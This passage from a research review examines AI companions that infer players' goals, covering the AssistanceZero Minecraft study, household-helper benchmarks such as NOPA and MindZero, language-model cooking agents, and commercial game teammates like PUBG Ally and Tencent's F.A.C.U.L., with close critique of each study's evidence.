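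People also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. This is the best evidence that the method works outside simulation, but the significance test was one-sided. Such a test looks only for an improvement, so it reaches significance more easily than the usual two-sided test. The measure also leaves out walking, thinking and time spent watching the companion. The fall from 200 actions to 158 came from the simulated player, so it is not an estimate of how much work these 16 people saved.

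### Learning from a correction

The companion's responses to corrections impressed participants most. In one example, it had built the stone walls of a house one block too tall. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the companion helped break the rest. The companion also watched a player start a roof and continued building it while the player worked elsewhere.

Nobody programmed either behaviour. The network does not change during a game, so the companion "learns" only by updating its prediction of the house. It probably treats a broken block as strong evidence that the block doesn't belong, because people rarely break blocks that do. Walls in the training houses usually have level tops, so a broken block is also evidence against its neighbours. Once a neighbour seems more likely to be wrong than right, breaking it has a positive expected reward.

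In the block-stacking example of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the player could not stop a robot that had the wrong shape in mind, because the only right move for the wide shape was also a sensible move for the tall one. A game that lets players undo things gives them a much clearer way to object, because breaking a block makes sense only if the block is in the wrong place.

The evidence for this behaviour comes from videos and participants' comments. The paper does not report how often the companion inferred the right or wrong thing from a correction. The companion also starts afresh with each new house, so a player who dislikes tall walls would have to demonstrate that preference again.

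### What copying a blueprint leaves out

All 16 participants copied a house that somebody else had designed, so they knew from the start where every block belonged. They each received a $20 gift card. Many Minecraft players make up the house as they go along. The study measured how well a companion helps someone carry out a finished plan, which is only part of what a builder does.

The design also keeps the player's goal fixed for the whole game, in training as well as in the test, whereas the ghost-hunting dog's formula allowed for a player switching targets. If a player decided halfway through to add a tower, the companion could take the first blocks for mistakes and start breaking them. The study doesn't show how quickly it would recognize the new goal.

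*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier assistance games in general. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may later decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and then remember that it should be dairy-free. In the paper's version, the person has a set of goals in ordinary language that can grow and shrink. After each exchange, a language model proposes new goals, drops unlikely ones and ranks the rest.

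They tested this method on grocery shopping, household robot tasks and coding, with language models acting as the users and doing most of the grading. In each domain, at least one version of the method matched or beat systems that did not keep an explicit list of goals. In a separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the best ranking method was always right when the correct answer was among the candidates. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, it was right only a third of the time. The Minecraft companion avoids this difficulty because its cell-by-cell predictions can represent any building that fits in the grid, but few goals outside the game can be represented this way.

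A player could also describe the house through a language-model interface like the one in *Talking-to-Build* (2025), but only if they already know what they want.

Some players want to get better at building, but a companion rewarded for every correct block has no reason to let them practice. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an assistance game is the wrong model for coaching because the coach and the learner should have different rewards. Their learner wants to perform well now, while the coach's reward depends on how well the learner would do without help. The coach therefore sometimes steps back and lets the learner fail. They tested this approach with 33 people in a drone-racing simulator. After 40 minutes of training, lap times fell by an average of 27.9% with their coach, compared with 11.3%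 and 6.2% for two other coaching methods.

The objection applies to a reward that only counts blocks, but not to assistance games in general, because the shared reward could also include the player's future skill.

An assistant can also leave the interesting decisions to the person. Anca Dragan, who worked on AssistanceZero, also worked on *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* by Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), which trains a coding assistant without inferring the programmer's goal. The method starts at a random point in a program that someone has already written, finds the longest continuation that is still predictable to a language model, and trains the assistant to write that much and then stop. The assistant handles the routine parts and leaves the next real choice to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the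 time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often.

A building companion could follow the same principle as the coding assistant and act only when it can predict what the player will do. It would then dig out the foundation and leave the windows to the player. The autocomplete companion in Minecraft worked this way and built just 2% of the house. The coding assistant could probably predict much more of what its user was about to do, because it started from a large language model trained on a huge amount of text. The two results don't settle whether this kind of help would work in a building game.

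### Later work with the building game

Laidlaw and colleagues released their code, but no independent group appears to have repeated the study with people. The only public reuse of the game seems to be BlockAssist, from Gensyn, a company that develops ways to train AI across many separate computers. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, the program follows the AssistanceZero setup, with a neural network, a tree search and a goal that only the player knows. After each session, the player's own machine trains a new version of the companion on the recorded game. In principle, this would let the companion remember a player's preferences, such as a dislike of tall walls.

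Neither Gensyn's launch post nor its documentation, *BlockAssist (Paused)*, reports measurements of whether players needed fewer actions or whether the companion improved between sessions. Gensyn no longer maintains BlockAssist. The company also applied the idea to programming with CodeAssist, which learns from whether users keep, edit or delete the code it writes.

Theorists have also studied what happens when the same two partners play many times. In the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person rarely changes how they signal their goal, and the assistant does most of the adapting. This seems reasonable for a player and a companion, since few players want to relearn the game to suit their helper. But nobody has tried the algorithms in Minecraft, where a house takes a couple of hundred blocks, and each round in the model has just one action by the person and one reply by the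 assistant.

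## Experiments with language models that infer goals from actions

AssistanceZero learned what houses look like by playing many games in which the training program had the blueprint. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about kitchens, food and table settings, so they might recognize a goal with much less practice. Researchers test this in gridworlds, where a person moves coloured objects around a small map, and in simulated homes, where a person fetches plates, glasses or food from different rooms. The helper watches the person, keeps several guesses about the goal, and has to start helping before the goal is obvious.

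*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) criticizes goal-inference methods that help only once they are confident, because with many possible goals they may become confident too late to help. It adds that a method using the same prior for everyone can't learn that one person makes coffee at eight every morning.

### The household test

Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Watch-And-Help*, built the first version of the household test. A helper watches a simulated person, Alice, do a task once, then joins her in a different apartment where she has the same goal. A goal is a list such as "two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table". The main measure is the speedup:

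speedup = (steps Alice needs alone / steps she needs with the helper) − 1

With a speedup of 25%, a task that takes 100 steps alone takes 80 with help.

In *Watch-And-Help*, a helper given a random goal frequently undid Alice's work, and the two came into conflict in 40% of the test episodes. In another 90 trials, 12 people took turns controlling Alice. People completed more tasks with the random-goal helper than the simulated Alice did. They noticed the conflict and worked on other parts of the task first, whereas the simulated Alice kept competing for the same objects. Tests with simulated people can therefore exaggerate the damage from a wrong guess.

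Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, removed the demonstration, so the helper has to infer the goal while it helps. Their program keeps 20 guesses and predicts the person's next moves for each. It discards a guess when the person does something outside the predicted plan. It then scores each small job it could do, such as putting a plate on the kitchen table. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the score is

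P(job is needed) × (steps the person would take − steps the helper would take) − steps the helper would take − extra disruption to the home

The program estimates the probability from the share of guesses that include the job. It counts the difference in brackets as zero if the helper would be slower. Suppose all 20 guesses involve two plates, but 12 put them on the kitchen table and eight on the coffee table. Taking the plates to the kitchen table has a 60% chance of being right, while handing them to the person is useful either way. In one of the paper's examples, the helper hands the plates to the person. In another, it puts back a fork once it infers that the person has enough.

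Keeping several guesses about the goal gave a larger speedup than acting on only the most likely one, especially when the network that proposed the goals had little training data. The methods ranked in the same order when ten people played the main character. A helper that knew the true goal reached a speedup of 129%, so uncertainty about the goal can greatly reduce how much a helper speeds things up.

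### How MindZero learns without knowing the goals

The network in NOPA learned from recordings labelled with the true goal. Labels like these are easy to get in a simulator but expensive in real homes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models to infer goals from recorded behaviour alone. For each moment in a recording, training works as follows:

1. The model reads what the person has done so far and lists several possible goals, with a probability *q* for each.
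2. A separate program estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each goal. In the gridworld this is a planner, and in the home it is a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B.
3. Each goal also gets a prior probability. In the gridworld all goals are equally likely. In the home, the larger model judges whether they make sense, so putting an apple in the dishwasher scores very low.
4. The model receives a reward for the whole list:

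R = Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

The first sum rewards plausible goals that would make the person's actions likely. The second part, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the list, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly.

The rectangle in Minecraft shows why both parts are necessary. The prior was 0.5 for a house and 0.5 for a wall, and the player's first block had a probability of 0.6 under the house and 0.2 under the wall. The reward then depends on how much probability the model gives to the house:

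| Probability of a house | Reward without entropy | Reward with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.75 | −1.06 |
| 0.75 | −1.48 | −0.92 |
| 1 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

Without the entropy term, the model would earn the most reward by reporting complete certainty. The term makes 0.75 the best answer, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives. The reward therefore trains the model to approximate inverse planning, even though the formula doesn't use the true goal.

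The model writes 32 lists for each moment, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. After training, the model no longer needs the planner or the larger model, and it writes its guesses from the history in a single pass.

*AutoToM* (2025) instead does the calculation during use, with separate language-model calls to propose goals and estimate probabilities. On two-choice questions about people in a simulated home, a MindZero model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) answered 72.7% correctly. AutoToM answered 54.7% correctly with the same underlying model and used more than 13 times as much computation. With Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, AutoToM reached 80.2%, higher than any MindZero model.

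### Speedups with simulated people

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models as helpers in a gridworld and a household. The gridworld is a ten-by-ten grid with eight objects, and the simulated person wants to place two of them next to each other. The household test is the online version of Watch-And-Help, with the same planner that NOPA uses to choose jobs.

| Source of the guesses | Gridworld speedup | Household speedup |
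|---|---|---|
| Random goal | 0.0% | −2.2% |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters, before training | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen, 235 billion parameters | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| MindZero, 4 billion parameters | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| MindZero, 8 billion parameters | 24.5% | 17.4% |

In the gridworld, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash kept changing their guesses about the goal, so the helper turned towards one object, then another, and the task ended before it had picked anything up. A helper that changes its guess at every step can be useless even if some of its guesses are right.

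This comparison was not entirely fair to the large models. MindZero's instructions included the fact that the simulated person always fetches the nearer object first, but the other models' instructions left this out. MindZero had also trained on 1,000 recordings from the same gridworld. The off-the-shelf models did badly in this set-up, but they might have done better with the same hint, or with a simple rule that made the helper finish one job before switching to another.

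With only 16 household test episodes, the gap between 19.1% and 17.7% is too small to mean much. More surprisingly, the small model did better than Qwen3-235B, which had graded its guesses during training. Judging whether a person's actions fit a given goal may be easier than thinking of the right goal. MindZero needed only 20 recorded household episodes for this training.

The researchers ran the large models without extended reasoning because a helper has to respond quickly. They left AutoToM out of the helping tests because it was too slow. They also didn't compare MindZero with NOPA's own way of guessing goals. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are no longer the newest models, so the table is weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

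### What happens without uncertainty

The researchers retrained the 4-billion-parameter household model with parts of the method removed:

| Version | Household speedup |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| No prior | 17.0% |
| One guess instead of several | 10.3% |
| No entropy term | 5.2% |

A model without the prior can earn reward by listing every object in the apartment as part of the goal, because this makes almost anything the person picks up look likely. But removing the prior did little harm in practice.

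Allowing only one guess nearly halved the speedup, probably because many goals fit the person's moves early in a task. This agrees with the results from NOPA, which used a different method to guess goals.

The version without the entropy term did even worse than the version with a single guess, although it could still list several goals. The researchers attribute the drop to overconfidence, but overconfidence alone should only make a list about as bad as a single guess. The entropy term also leads the model to try a wider range of goals during training, which was probably part of the benefit. The 5.2% therefore doesn't isolate how much accounting for uncertainty improves the model's help.

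### Trials with people

Twelve students at Johns Hopkins University then took the place of the simulated person in four household tasks. The table shows the average number of steps they needed:

| Task | Alone | Qwen before training | MindZero | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| 5 | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| 8 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| 13 | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |

The average speedup was 2.6% with the untrained model, 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. People were faster with MindZero in all four tasks, while the untrained model slowed them down in two. This is encouraging because MindZero had been trained only on simulated people.

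The researchers found no significant difference between MindZero and Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.24) and describe their performance as comparable. But the published standard errors match the spread across only four task averages, and the p-value matches a one-sided test on those four pairs. A test this small could detect only a very large difference, so the trial doesn't show which of the two is better. It also measured steps, not whether people liked the help.

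*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) also found, in a pilot study, that inferring the goal helped. A language model kept probabilities for four possible goals and updated them from what people did and said. Teams needed an average of 5.2 steps, compared with 6.4 when the same system did not infer the partner's goal and 10.2 with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Four goals is a very short list, though, and a companion in an open-ended game would first have to work out what the possible goals are.

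### Thinking fast enough to help

Many of these tests count steps rather than seconds, so they don't penalize a helper for keeping someone waiting. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of delay by having language models play a real-time version of Overcooked alone. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered quickly but mostly chose useless actions. Some larger models chose good actions but took so long that penalties for missed orders pushed their scores below zero. Models that reasoned at length before answering did worse than many of the small ones. All the models scored lower than a finite-state machine, which follows hand-written rules for moving from one job to the next.

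These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be faster and better, but the researchers' solution doesn't depend on a particular model. Their companion, DPT-Agent, uses the state machine to keep cooking while a language model analyzes the partner's behavior in the background and rewrites the machine's rules. When playing with people, it scored higher than other language-model agents did, and people rated it more highly. *DPMT* (2025) divides the work in a similar way, but a small language model chooses the actions while a slower system infers the partner's intentions.

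The language model can also do its work before the game starts, as when Chirra and colleagues had models write cooking programs. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two sets of if-then rules, one to predict the partner's next job and one to choose the companion's. The program tries the rules in practice games, and the language model revises the branches that caused problems. This approach cut the delay during play by 97.1%.

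When paired with AI partners, the resulting companion beat eight other methods in eight of ten combinations of kitchen and starting position. The paper reports a headline gain of 35.4% over the average of the other methods, some of which were weak. The companion's lead over the best of them was usually much smaller. In Cramped Room, for example, it scored 182 from one starting position, and the next-best method scored 176. From one side of Forced Coordination, it scored only 36, while an older population-trained agent scored 61.

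MindZero's single pass also saves time, and its models are small enough to run on a player's own computer. To stop repeatedly turning around, the gridworld helper needed steadier guesses, or a planner that responded less to each new guess, rather than more speed.

### Language models in the kitchen

In *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models have to cooperate by talking. Two cooks work in separate areas with different equipment and exchange items across a counter. Only one knows the recipe, so that cook has to tell the other what to do. The 30 tasks have six levels of difficulty, based on how many actions one cook has to perform for the other.

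GPT-4o, the strongest of the ten models tested, completed 94% of attempts at the easiest level but only 4% at the hardest. Ten people did almost perfectly at every level. Most models were better at responding to a request than at making the right one, and later requests in a task went wrong more often than the first. Spelling out the recipe action by action helped but did not stop the decline. The models handled a later action much better when the researchers moved it to the start of the task, so they seem to have had trouble keeping track of their progress.

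All ten models are now old. *DUOCOOK* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in 20 three-dimensional kitchens, some with moving floors or separate work areas. The model gets a view of the kitchen from above and chooses jobs and target squares, while the game handles the walking. Each game has four orders. The paper also tested a simple hand-written program that could read the exact location of every station.

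| Controller | Orders completed | Valid commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.0% | 84.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.8% | 75.6% |
| Hand-written program | 21.3% | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 12.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.8% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.5% | 49.7% |

No model completed all four orders in any game. The deadline may be part of the reason, since the last order arrives with only a quarter of the game left. Each model played each kitchen just once under these conditions, with reasoning set to low effort, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

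GPT-6 Astra did much better in Chirra and colleagues' kitchens, where it wrote its program in advance. In DuoCook, it had to choose each job from an image while the orders were running. The games differ in other ways too, but the low scores don't necessarily mean the model is bad at cooperating. It completed 58% of orders in the three kitchens where the cooks work in separate areas and must pass items to each other, compared with 8% for the hand-written program.

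DuoCook doesn't test the main difficulty of helping a person, because one model controls both cooks. The model decides for each cook separately, but the instructions it receives for one cook include the other's current job and target. Both cooks also share a goal that the model is given from the start. A companion would have to infer what an independent player was doing and why, and the player might change plans in response to the companion. Jiao and colleagues also paused the game whenever the model was choosing an action, so the scores don't show whether any of these models could keep up with a person.

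## Companions in commercial games

A multiplayer shooter can't pause while a companion's language model computes its next action, because other players are still fighting. Studios have usually solved this problem by scripting their companions.

A scripted companion typically runs on a behaviour tree, a hand-built decision structure that the game checks many times a second. Each branch pairs a condition with an action, and the game checks the branches in order of priority. A soldier might take cover if it is under fire, revive the player if they are down, carry out the player's last order if there is one, and otherwise follow the player. Designers know roughly what the companion will do, and can fix the branch responsible when it does something silly.

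The player gives orders with a hotkey or a command wheel, a ring of options such as "attack" and "retreat". These orders have no specific target, as Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *F.A.C.U.L.*, which describes a voice-controlled companion from the Chinese company Tencent. A player can't use them to say "take cover behind that tree", and adding an entry for every tree would make the wheel unusable.

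Language models have changed how players give orders much more than how companions move. In the systems that developers have described in any detail, a language model turns the player's words into actions the designers have already built, and conventional game code carries them out. DPT-Agent, the kitchen companion that kept cooking while a language model rewrote its rules, divided the work similarly.

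### How PUBG Ally works

In *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, players search an island for weapons and fight until one team is left. Krafton, the game's Korean publisher, released its AI teammate, PUBG Ally, in public beta in June 2026. Hyunseung Kim, the research lead, and Yujeong Son, the project manager, explained the design in NVIDIA's interview *How KRAFTON Built PUBG Ally* (2026). NVIDIA supplied the speech-recognition and language models, so the interview is partly an advertisement, but it is unusually specific about the engineering.

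Suppose a player asks Ally to find a scope for a rifle:

1. A speech-recognition model turns the request into text.
2. A language model with 2 billion parameters fetches the information it needs from the game. It has tools for checking its own condition, the teammate's condition, nearby items and the state of any fight. Each tool returns plain text, such as which rifle Ally is holding and how many bullets are left.
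3. The language model produces a reply, an action or both.
4. Another model speaks the reply, and a behaviour tree carries out the action.

The tree also handles aiming, movement and immediate reactions in combat, so Ally can return fire while the language model is still working. Kim and Son said a significant part of the engineering was deciding which jobs to give the tree and which to give the language model. Events in the game can trigger the language model too, so Ally sometimes talks or acts before the player says anything.

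Krafton tried larger models on remote servers, but their replies often came too slowly for a fight. The small model runs on the player's graphics card, where the game already takes up much of the memory, so the team compressed the model to fit alongside the game on a card with 8 gigabytes of memory. They also kept part of the model's instructions the same from turn to turn, which lets the model reuse earlier calculations and process mainly what has changed.

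The team taught the small model about PUBG by giving a larger "teacher" model a specification of the map, the weapons and what Ally can do, then training the small model to imitate the teacher's answers. For the Korean version, the teacher was A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. The team also used the teacher's examples to train the small model to check the game again instead of relying on what it had read a few turns earlier, since a full magazine can be empty seconds later.

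Checking the game should keep Ally from inventing facts about the match. It helps less with understanding the player, because none of the tools Kim and Son list returns what the player is planning.

Ally also remembers the player's name, preferred weapons, favourite landing spots, past results, notable moments and any personal details they have shared between matches. In one playtest, a player asked Ally to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and from the next match onward Ally looked for one without being asked. Another player gave their name once and heard Ally use it in the following match. Kim and Son think moments like these made players treat Ally as an ongoing teammate, but they give only a few examples and don't report how often the memory was wrong or unwelcome.

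### Why the beta had one map and one mode

The beta ran only on the map Sanhok, in a mode called Ally Duo that pairs one player with Ally. Kim and Son said they chose a closed world because it made the later work far more manageable. The team could list every landmark and sort items into those Ally can use, those it can recognize but not use, and those that don't exist in this mode. This gave the teacher model a complete reference and let the testers tell whether an answer was right.

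A companion's job is also easier in a two-member team because it has only one person to listen to. In a squad of four, two players might give conflicting orders, or agree on a plan and expect the companion to fit in. Sheng and Paleja studied this situation in their kitchens with two people.

The test was also limited to players who had a PC with a compatible NVIDIA GeForce RTX card and at least 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to tbreak's *PUBG’s New AI Teammate Is Live, But You Need an RTX GPU*. The beta ran from 17 June to 7 a.m. UTC on 1 July. Players could have many matches with Ally in those two weeks, but the period was too short to show whether they would still want it after the novelty wore off. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the research, suggests distinguishing novelty from lasting benefit through trials over repeated sessions, with usage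 logs, interviews and a comparison version that doesn't adapt to the player.

### What is known about how players received it

Before the beta, Krafton rented whole internet cafés and recruited more than 1,000 PUBG players, who played about 40,000 matches with versions of Ally still in development. According to Inven Global, Kangwook Lee, the company's chief AI officer, said the team had built its own measure of a good teammate, a weighted sum of numbers about Ally's dialogue and actions. When testers ranked different versions during this period, their rankings differed significantly from those the measure had predicted. The team then released several versions with each update and adjusted the weights to fit what players valued.

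Krafton misjudged which teammate players would prefer, even though it had the game's complete records. Researchers who score a companion by counting soups or correct blocks could easily make the same mistake. Adjusting the measure's weights probably brought it closer to players' tastes, but a measure tuned to rankings can only show which version players like, not whether Ally understood what they were trying to do.

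On launch day, Darren Allan found many players sceptical or baffled, and some expecting the feature to be funny, as he reported for TechRadar in *'I look forward to the comedy that this feature will produce'* (Allan, 2026). They were mostly reacting to the idea, since hardly anyone could have played much by then. People who post about an AI teammate on its first day are also no more typical of players than people who volunteer to test one.

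Two weeks after the beta ended, Seong Jun-sik, who heads Krafton's research on AI for games, told Korean journalists that players dislike bots that play too well. Kwak Min-gu (2026), in *Krafton: "Users Dislike AI Bots That Are Too Good"*, quotes him as saying that the company is trying everything from a teammate that merely fills a place on the team to one as skilled as a person. He said the aim is a character that people want to play alongside, more than one that beats them. This fits the virtual-reality puzzle, where nobody preferred the companion that did everything. But Seong gave no figures, and players may dislike an overly skilled opponent for different reasons than an overly skilled partner.

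Krafton's chief executive, Kim Chang-han, said on a 29 July earnings call that the response to Ally's fun and quality was encouraging. He added that an upgraded version was in development and that the company was considering whether it could make money from it, Moon Young-soo (2026) reported in *Krafton: "PUBG Ally Received a Positive Response"*.

Hyunseung Kim was due to speak about Ally at a conference on 10 November. AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026), the programme entry for the talk, lists lessons from evaluation with real players and from live deployment as topics, but contains no results. Krafton held another earnings call the same day. Kwak's *Krafton: "700 Billion Won in Buybacks Is the Minimum"* (2026) covers the company's plans to sell specialized language models outside games and to develop a real-time voice model, but does not mention Ally. None of these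 public statements includes how many people tried the beta, how many came back for a second match, or how often Ally did something players didn't want.

### F.A.C.U.L.: working out which red truck the player means

The test of Tencent's companion, F.A.C.U.L., is better documented. The companion follows spoken orders such as "clear the second floor" in the tactical shooter *Arena Breakout: Infinite*. Wei and colleagues wanted it to understand complicated orders without running a large model on simple ones such as "go go go".

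Each order first goes to a small classifier with 104 million parameters. The classifier splits the order into parts, labels the people and objects in it, and assigns each part to one of 25 categories. From "Hold position at the red door, I will grab the loot", it extracts an instruction to move and a destination, the red door. It also has to identify that the player, not the companion, will collect the loot.

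The harder problem is getting the classifier to recognize when it doesn't understand. An ordinary classifier may be very confident about an order that fits none of its categories. The researchers therefore trained it on some orders it could not handle, and rewarded it for spreading its probability evenly over the possible answers. Leaving out a constant, training minimizes

error on supported orders − λ × average entropy on unsupported orders

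where λ sets how much the second part matters. If the order is to throw something, for instance, the classifier chooses between a grenade, smoke, food and water. When it can't tell which, it should give each about 25%. The low top score then sends the order to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

That model writes a short Python program using functions for moving, attacking, opening doors and so on, and behaviour trees carry out these actions. The program can include conditions. For example, if the player says they will open a door and a teammate should throw a grenade into the room, the companion has to wait until the door is open. The model also receives the player's earlier orders, which it needs to interpret an order like "back to the last room".

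The companion still has to find the object. Every object in the game comes with labels, a position, an orientation, a size and a list of spots that offer cover. The program first looks for labels that resemble the player's words, and if it finds too few candidates it also compares the words with pictures of the objects. It then ranks the candidates by how well they match, how close they are and whether they lie in the direction the player indicated. In the paper's example, the best match in words loses because it is too far away:

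| Candidate | Match with the words | Distance score | Direction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 (chosen) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Object 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Object 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

Given "the red sofa on the first floor of the motel", the program first finds the floor, then searches near it for the sofa. This is a limited kind of goal inference, because the player has said what they want and the companion uses the player's position and facing direction to fill in what they left out.

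### How often it gets an order right

Wei and colleagues collected 2,550 spoken orders from 100 sessions of play. Players gave each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and at least two experienced players reviewed the failures and wrote down what the companion should have done. The researchers then tested three versions of the system on these orders:

| Version | Correct | Orders per second | Delay |
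|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and word matching only | 73.9% | 2,050 | 599 ms |
| F.A.C.U.L. | 87.2% | 916 | 613 ms |
| Language model for every order, with picture matching | 89.2% | 210 | 614 ms |

The three delays are nearly the same, so a player would not notice that F.A.C.U.L. was any faster than the version that uses the language model every time. Tencent benefits because the same servers can handle more than four times as many orders, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a 77% cut in running costs. The delay of about 0.6 seconds appears to cover the models that interpret the order and find the object, but not speech recognition, which would take extra time.

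A separate test of interpretation alone shows how well the classifier recognizes when it is likely to be wrong. It handled 2,148 orders itself and passed 402 to the language model. Together they got 88.6% right, compared with 74.9% for the classifier alone, a difference of about 350 orders. The classifier must therefore have been wrong on at least 87% of the orders it passed on, so it rarely passed on an order unnecessarily. But the two models together still got about 290 orders wrong. By the same arithmetic, the classifier had been confident about more than 230 of those, or roughly one in nine of the orders it handled itself.

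At 87.2% accuracy, the full system would misinterpret about three orders in an average session of 25. Walking to the wrong tree wastes a few seconds, while throwing a grenade into the wrong room can lose the match. The companion should therefore be more certain before it throws a grenade, but the paper describes a single predefined threshold. When an order scores below it, the system turns to a second model rather than asking the player.

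The test may also overstate how well the system performs. The researchers treated the companion's response as the right answer if the player gave it a thumbs-up, but a hurried player might approve something that only roughly matched the order. Players who knew F.A.C.U.L. may also have learned to stop giving orders it failed to follow, which would make the 2,550 orders easier than those a newcomer would give.

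The researchers asked 24 players to compare four ways of playing: with F.A.C.U.L., with randomly matched people, with companions controlled by a command wheel, and alone. Players favoured F.A.C.U.L. and human teammates for enjoyment and for help with winning. They preferred F.A.C.U.L. for teamwork, following orders and efficiency, and overwhelmingly chose it for casual play. The command wheel came last on most questions.

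Wei and colleagues call this study preliminary. They chose people who played often and had already used F.A.C.U.L., so everyone could compare all four options, but people who had tried the companion and hated it were less likely to be available. The published results are a bar chart of preferences, without statistical tests or a comparison of how well people played. A random human teammate is also easy to outperform at following orders, since a stranger has no particular reason to obey.

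### Other teammates

Several other companies have put language models in charge of a squad. Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones and computers, demonstrated such a system in *Starship Troopers: Extermination*, a cooperative shooter. According to the AI and Games Conference's *Brains on the Battlefield* (2026), the player speaks to the squad, and a language model combines the order with the state of the game and each teammate's personality to produce a joint plan. The game's existing code still moves the characters, so a studio can add the system without rewriting the game. The entry reports no tests with players.

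Ubisoft's Teammates is a prototype shooter in which players direct AI squadmates by voice. Ubisoft says a few hundred players have tested it, but that figure doesn't show whether the squadmates helped them.

China has some of the most widely available companions. In *Are AI Gaming Companions a False Need?*, the business publication Shenxiang (2026) describes several in Tencent's shooter *Peacekeeper Elite*. The game's AI teammates have the faces and voices of celebrities and professional players. They follow tactical orders, console a player who is having a bad time, and remember from match to match how the player fights and likes to be addressed. An "AI war dog" called Bruce stands guard, carries supplies and rescues teammates on spoken command.

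In *Justice*, an online role-playing game from NetEase, players have AI retainers who travel with them, pose for photographs, run errands and learn combat skills. NetEase reported more than 40 million retainers by July 2026. The feature is therefore widespread, but this count of characters doesn't measure how many people use their retainers regularly or find them helpful.

NetEase also planned an AI teammate for the combat game *Naraka: Bladepoint* that would run on the player's own computer, according to a TechPowerUp report on an NVIDIA announcement. Wei and colleagues criticize Naraka's companion system for focusing on conversation and neglecting what is happening in the match. Their criticism is reasonable, since a talkative teammate is not much use if it can't follow the match, but most of them work for Tencent, one of NetEase's main rivals.

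Shenxiang says a teammate that misreads the player's tactics can make a shooter worse by blocking a doorway, taking a kill the player wanted or standing in the line of fire. A companion with too much independence may also upset the game's economy if players find ways to make it collect resources for them. These are a commentator's concerns and not measurements, but they suggest why a studio would want to limit a companion to a short list of approved actions.

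### Assistants that read the screen

Some companions run outside the game and read the screen. They can work with many games because studios don't have to build them in. But they can't directly access the exact data that Ally gets from its tools, so they have to recognize things like a half-empty magazine from the image, and they can't see anything off the screen. They generally talk to the player but don't play the game themselves.

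Shenxiang divides these assistants by purpose. Hakko AI gives spoken tactical advice to players who are stuck, so they don't have to leave the game to look up a guide. Doudou AI and OBeeBee provide company through cartoon characters that praise a good shot, joke about a bad one and occasionally offer a tip. Lenovo has built a gaming assistant into its tablets, and Sony has put one in a controller. Microsoft began testing its own assistant, Gaming Copilot, in 2025. In other products, the relationship with a character is the whole game.

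The independent assistants mostly run on PCs, because phone operating systems restrict what one program can see of another. Several of their makers hope players will also use the assistants outside games. Liu Binxin, who founded Doudou AI, wants it to keep people company while they watch shows, shop or take online classes.

Helping a player who seems stuck could require inferring what they want. Someone who has walked around the same room for five minutes may be looking for a hidden door, trying to solve a puzzle without hints, or enjoying the scenery. Advice that helps the first player would spoil the game for the second. The assistant can avoid most of this difficulty if the player asks a question. Shenxiang's descriptions don't show how well any of these products can tell such players apart when the player hasn't asked anything.

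### What these companions infer

Most of the products interpret what a player says and remember what the player likes. Few of their makers describe a companion that keeps estimating what the player is trying to do, as the ghost-hunting dog does with its partner's target.

In PUBG, as in the cooking games, the main goal is already known. Both partners want to be on the last team alive. NVIDIA's launch notice for the beta describes Ally making its own decisions about looting, fighting and navigation, but it can do all of these to win the game without knowing what the player wants. Someone who keeps avoiding gunfire might be short of ammunition, holding back until the final circle or showing a friend around the island. Ally can read the player's ammunition count from the game, but it would have to infer the other two reasons from how the player moves or what they say.

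The Beryl request is closer to proactive help, since Ally looked for the rifle unprompted, but the player had named it aloud in an earlier match. Kim and Son don't explain whether Ally also learns weapon preferences by watching what people pick up. A remembered request can also mislead, for example if the player only wanted to try the Beryl once. The survey of AI in games recommends that a system track which preferences it has inferred and which changes the player has accepted or rejected, and let players see and correct them.

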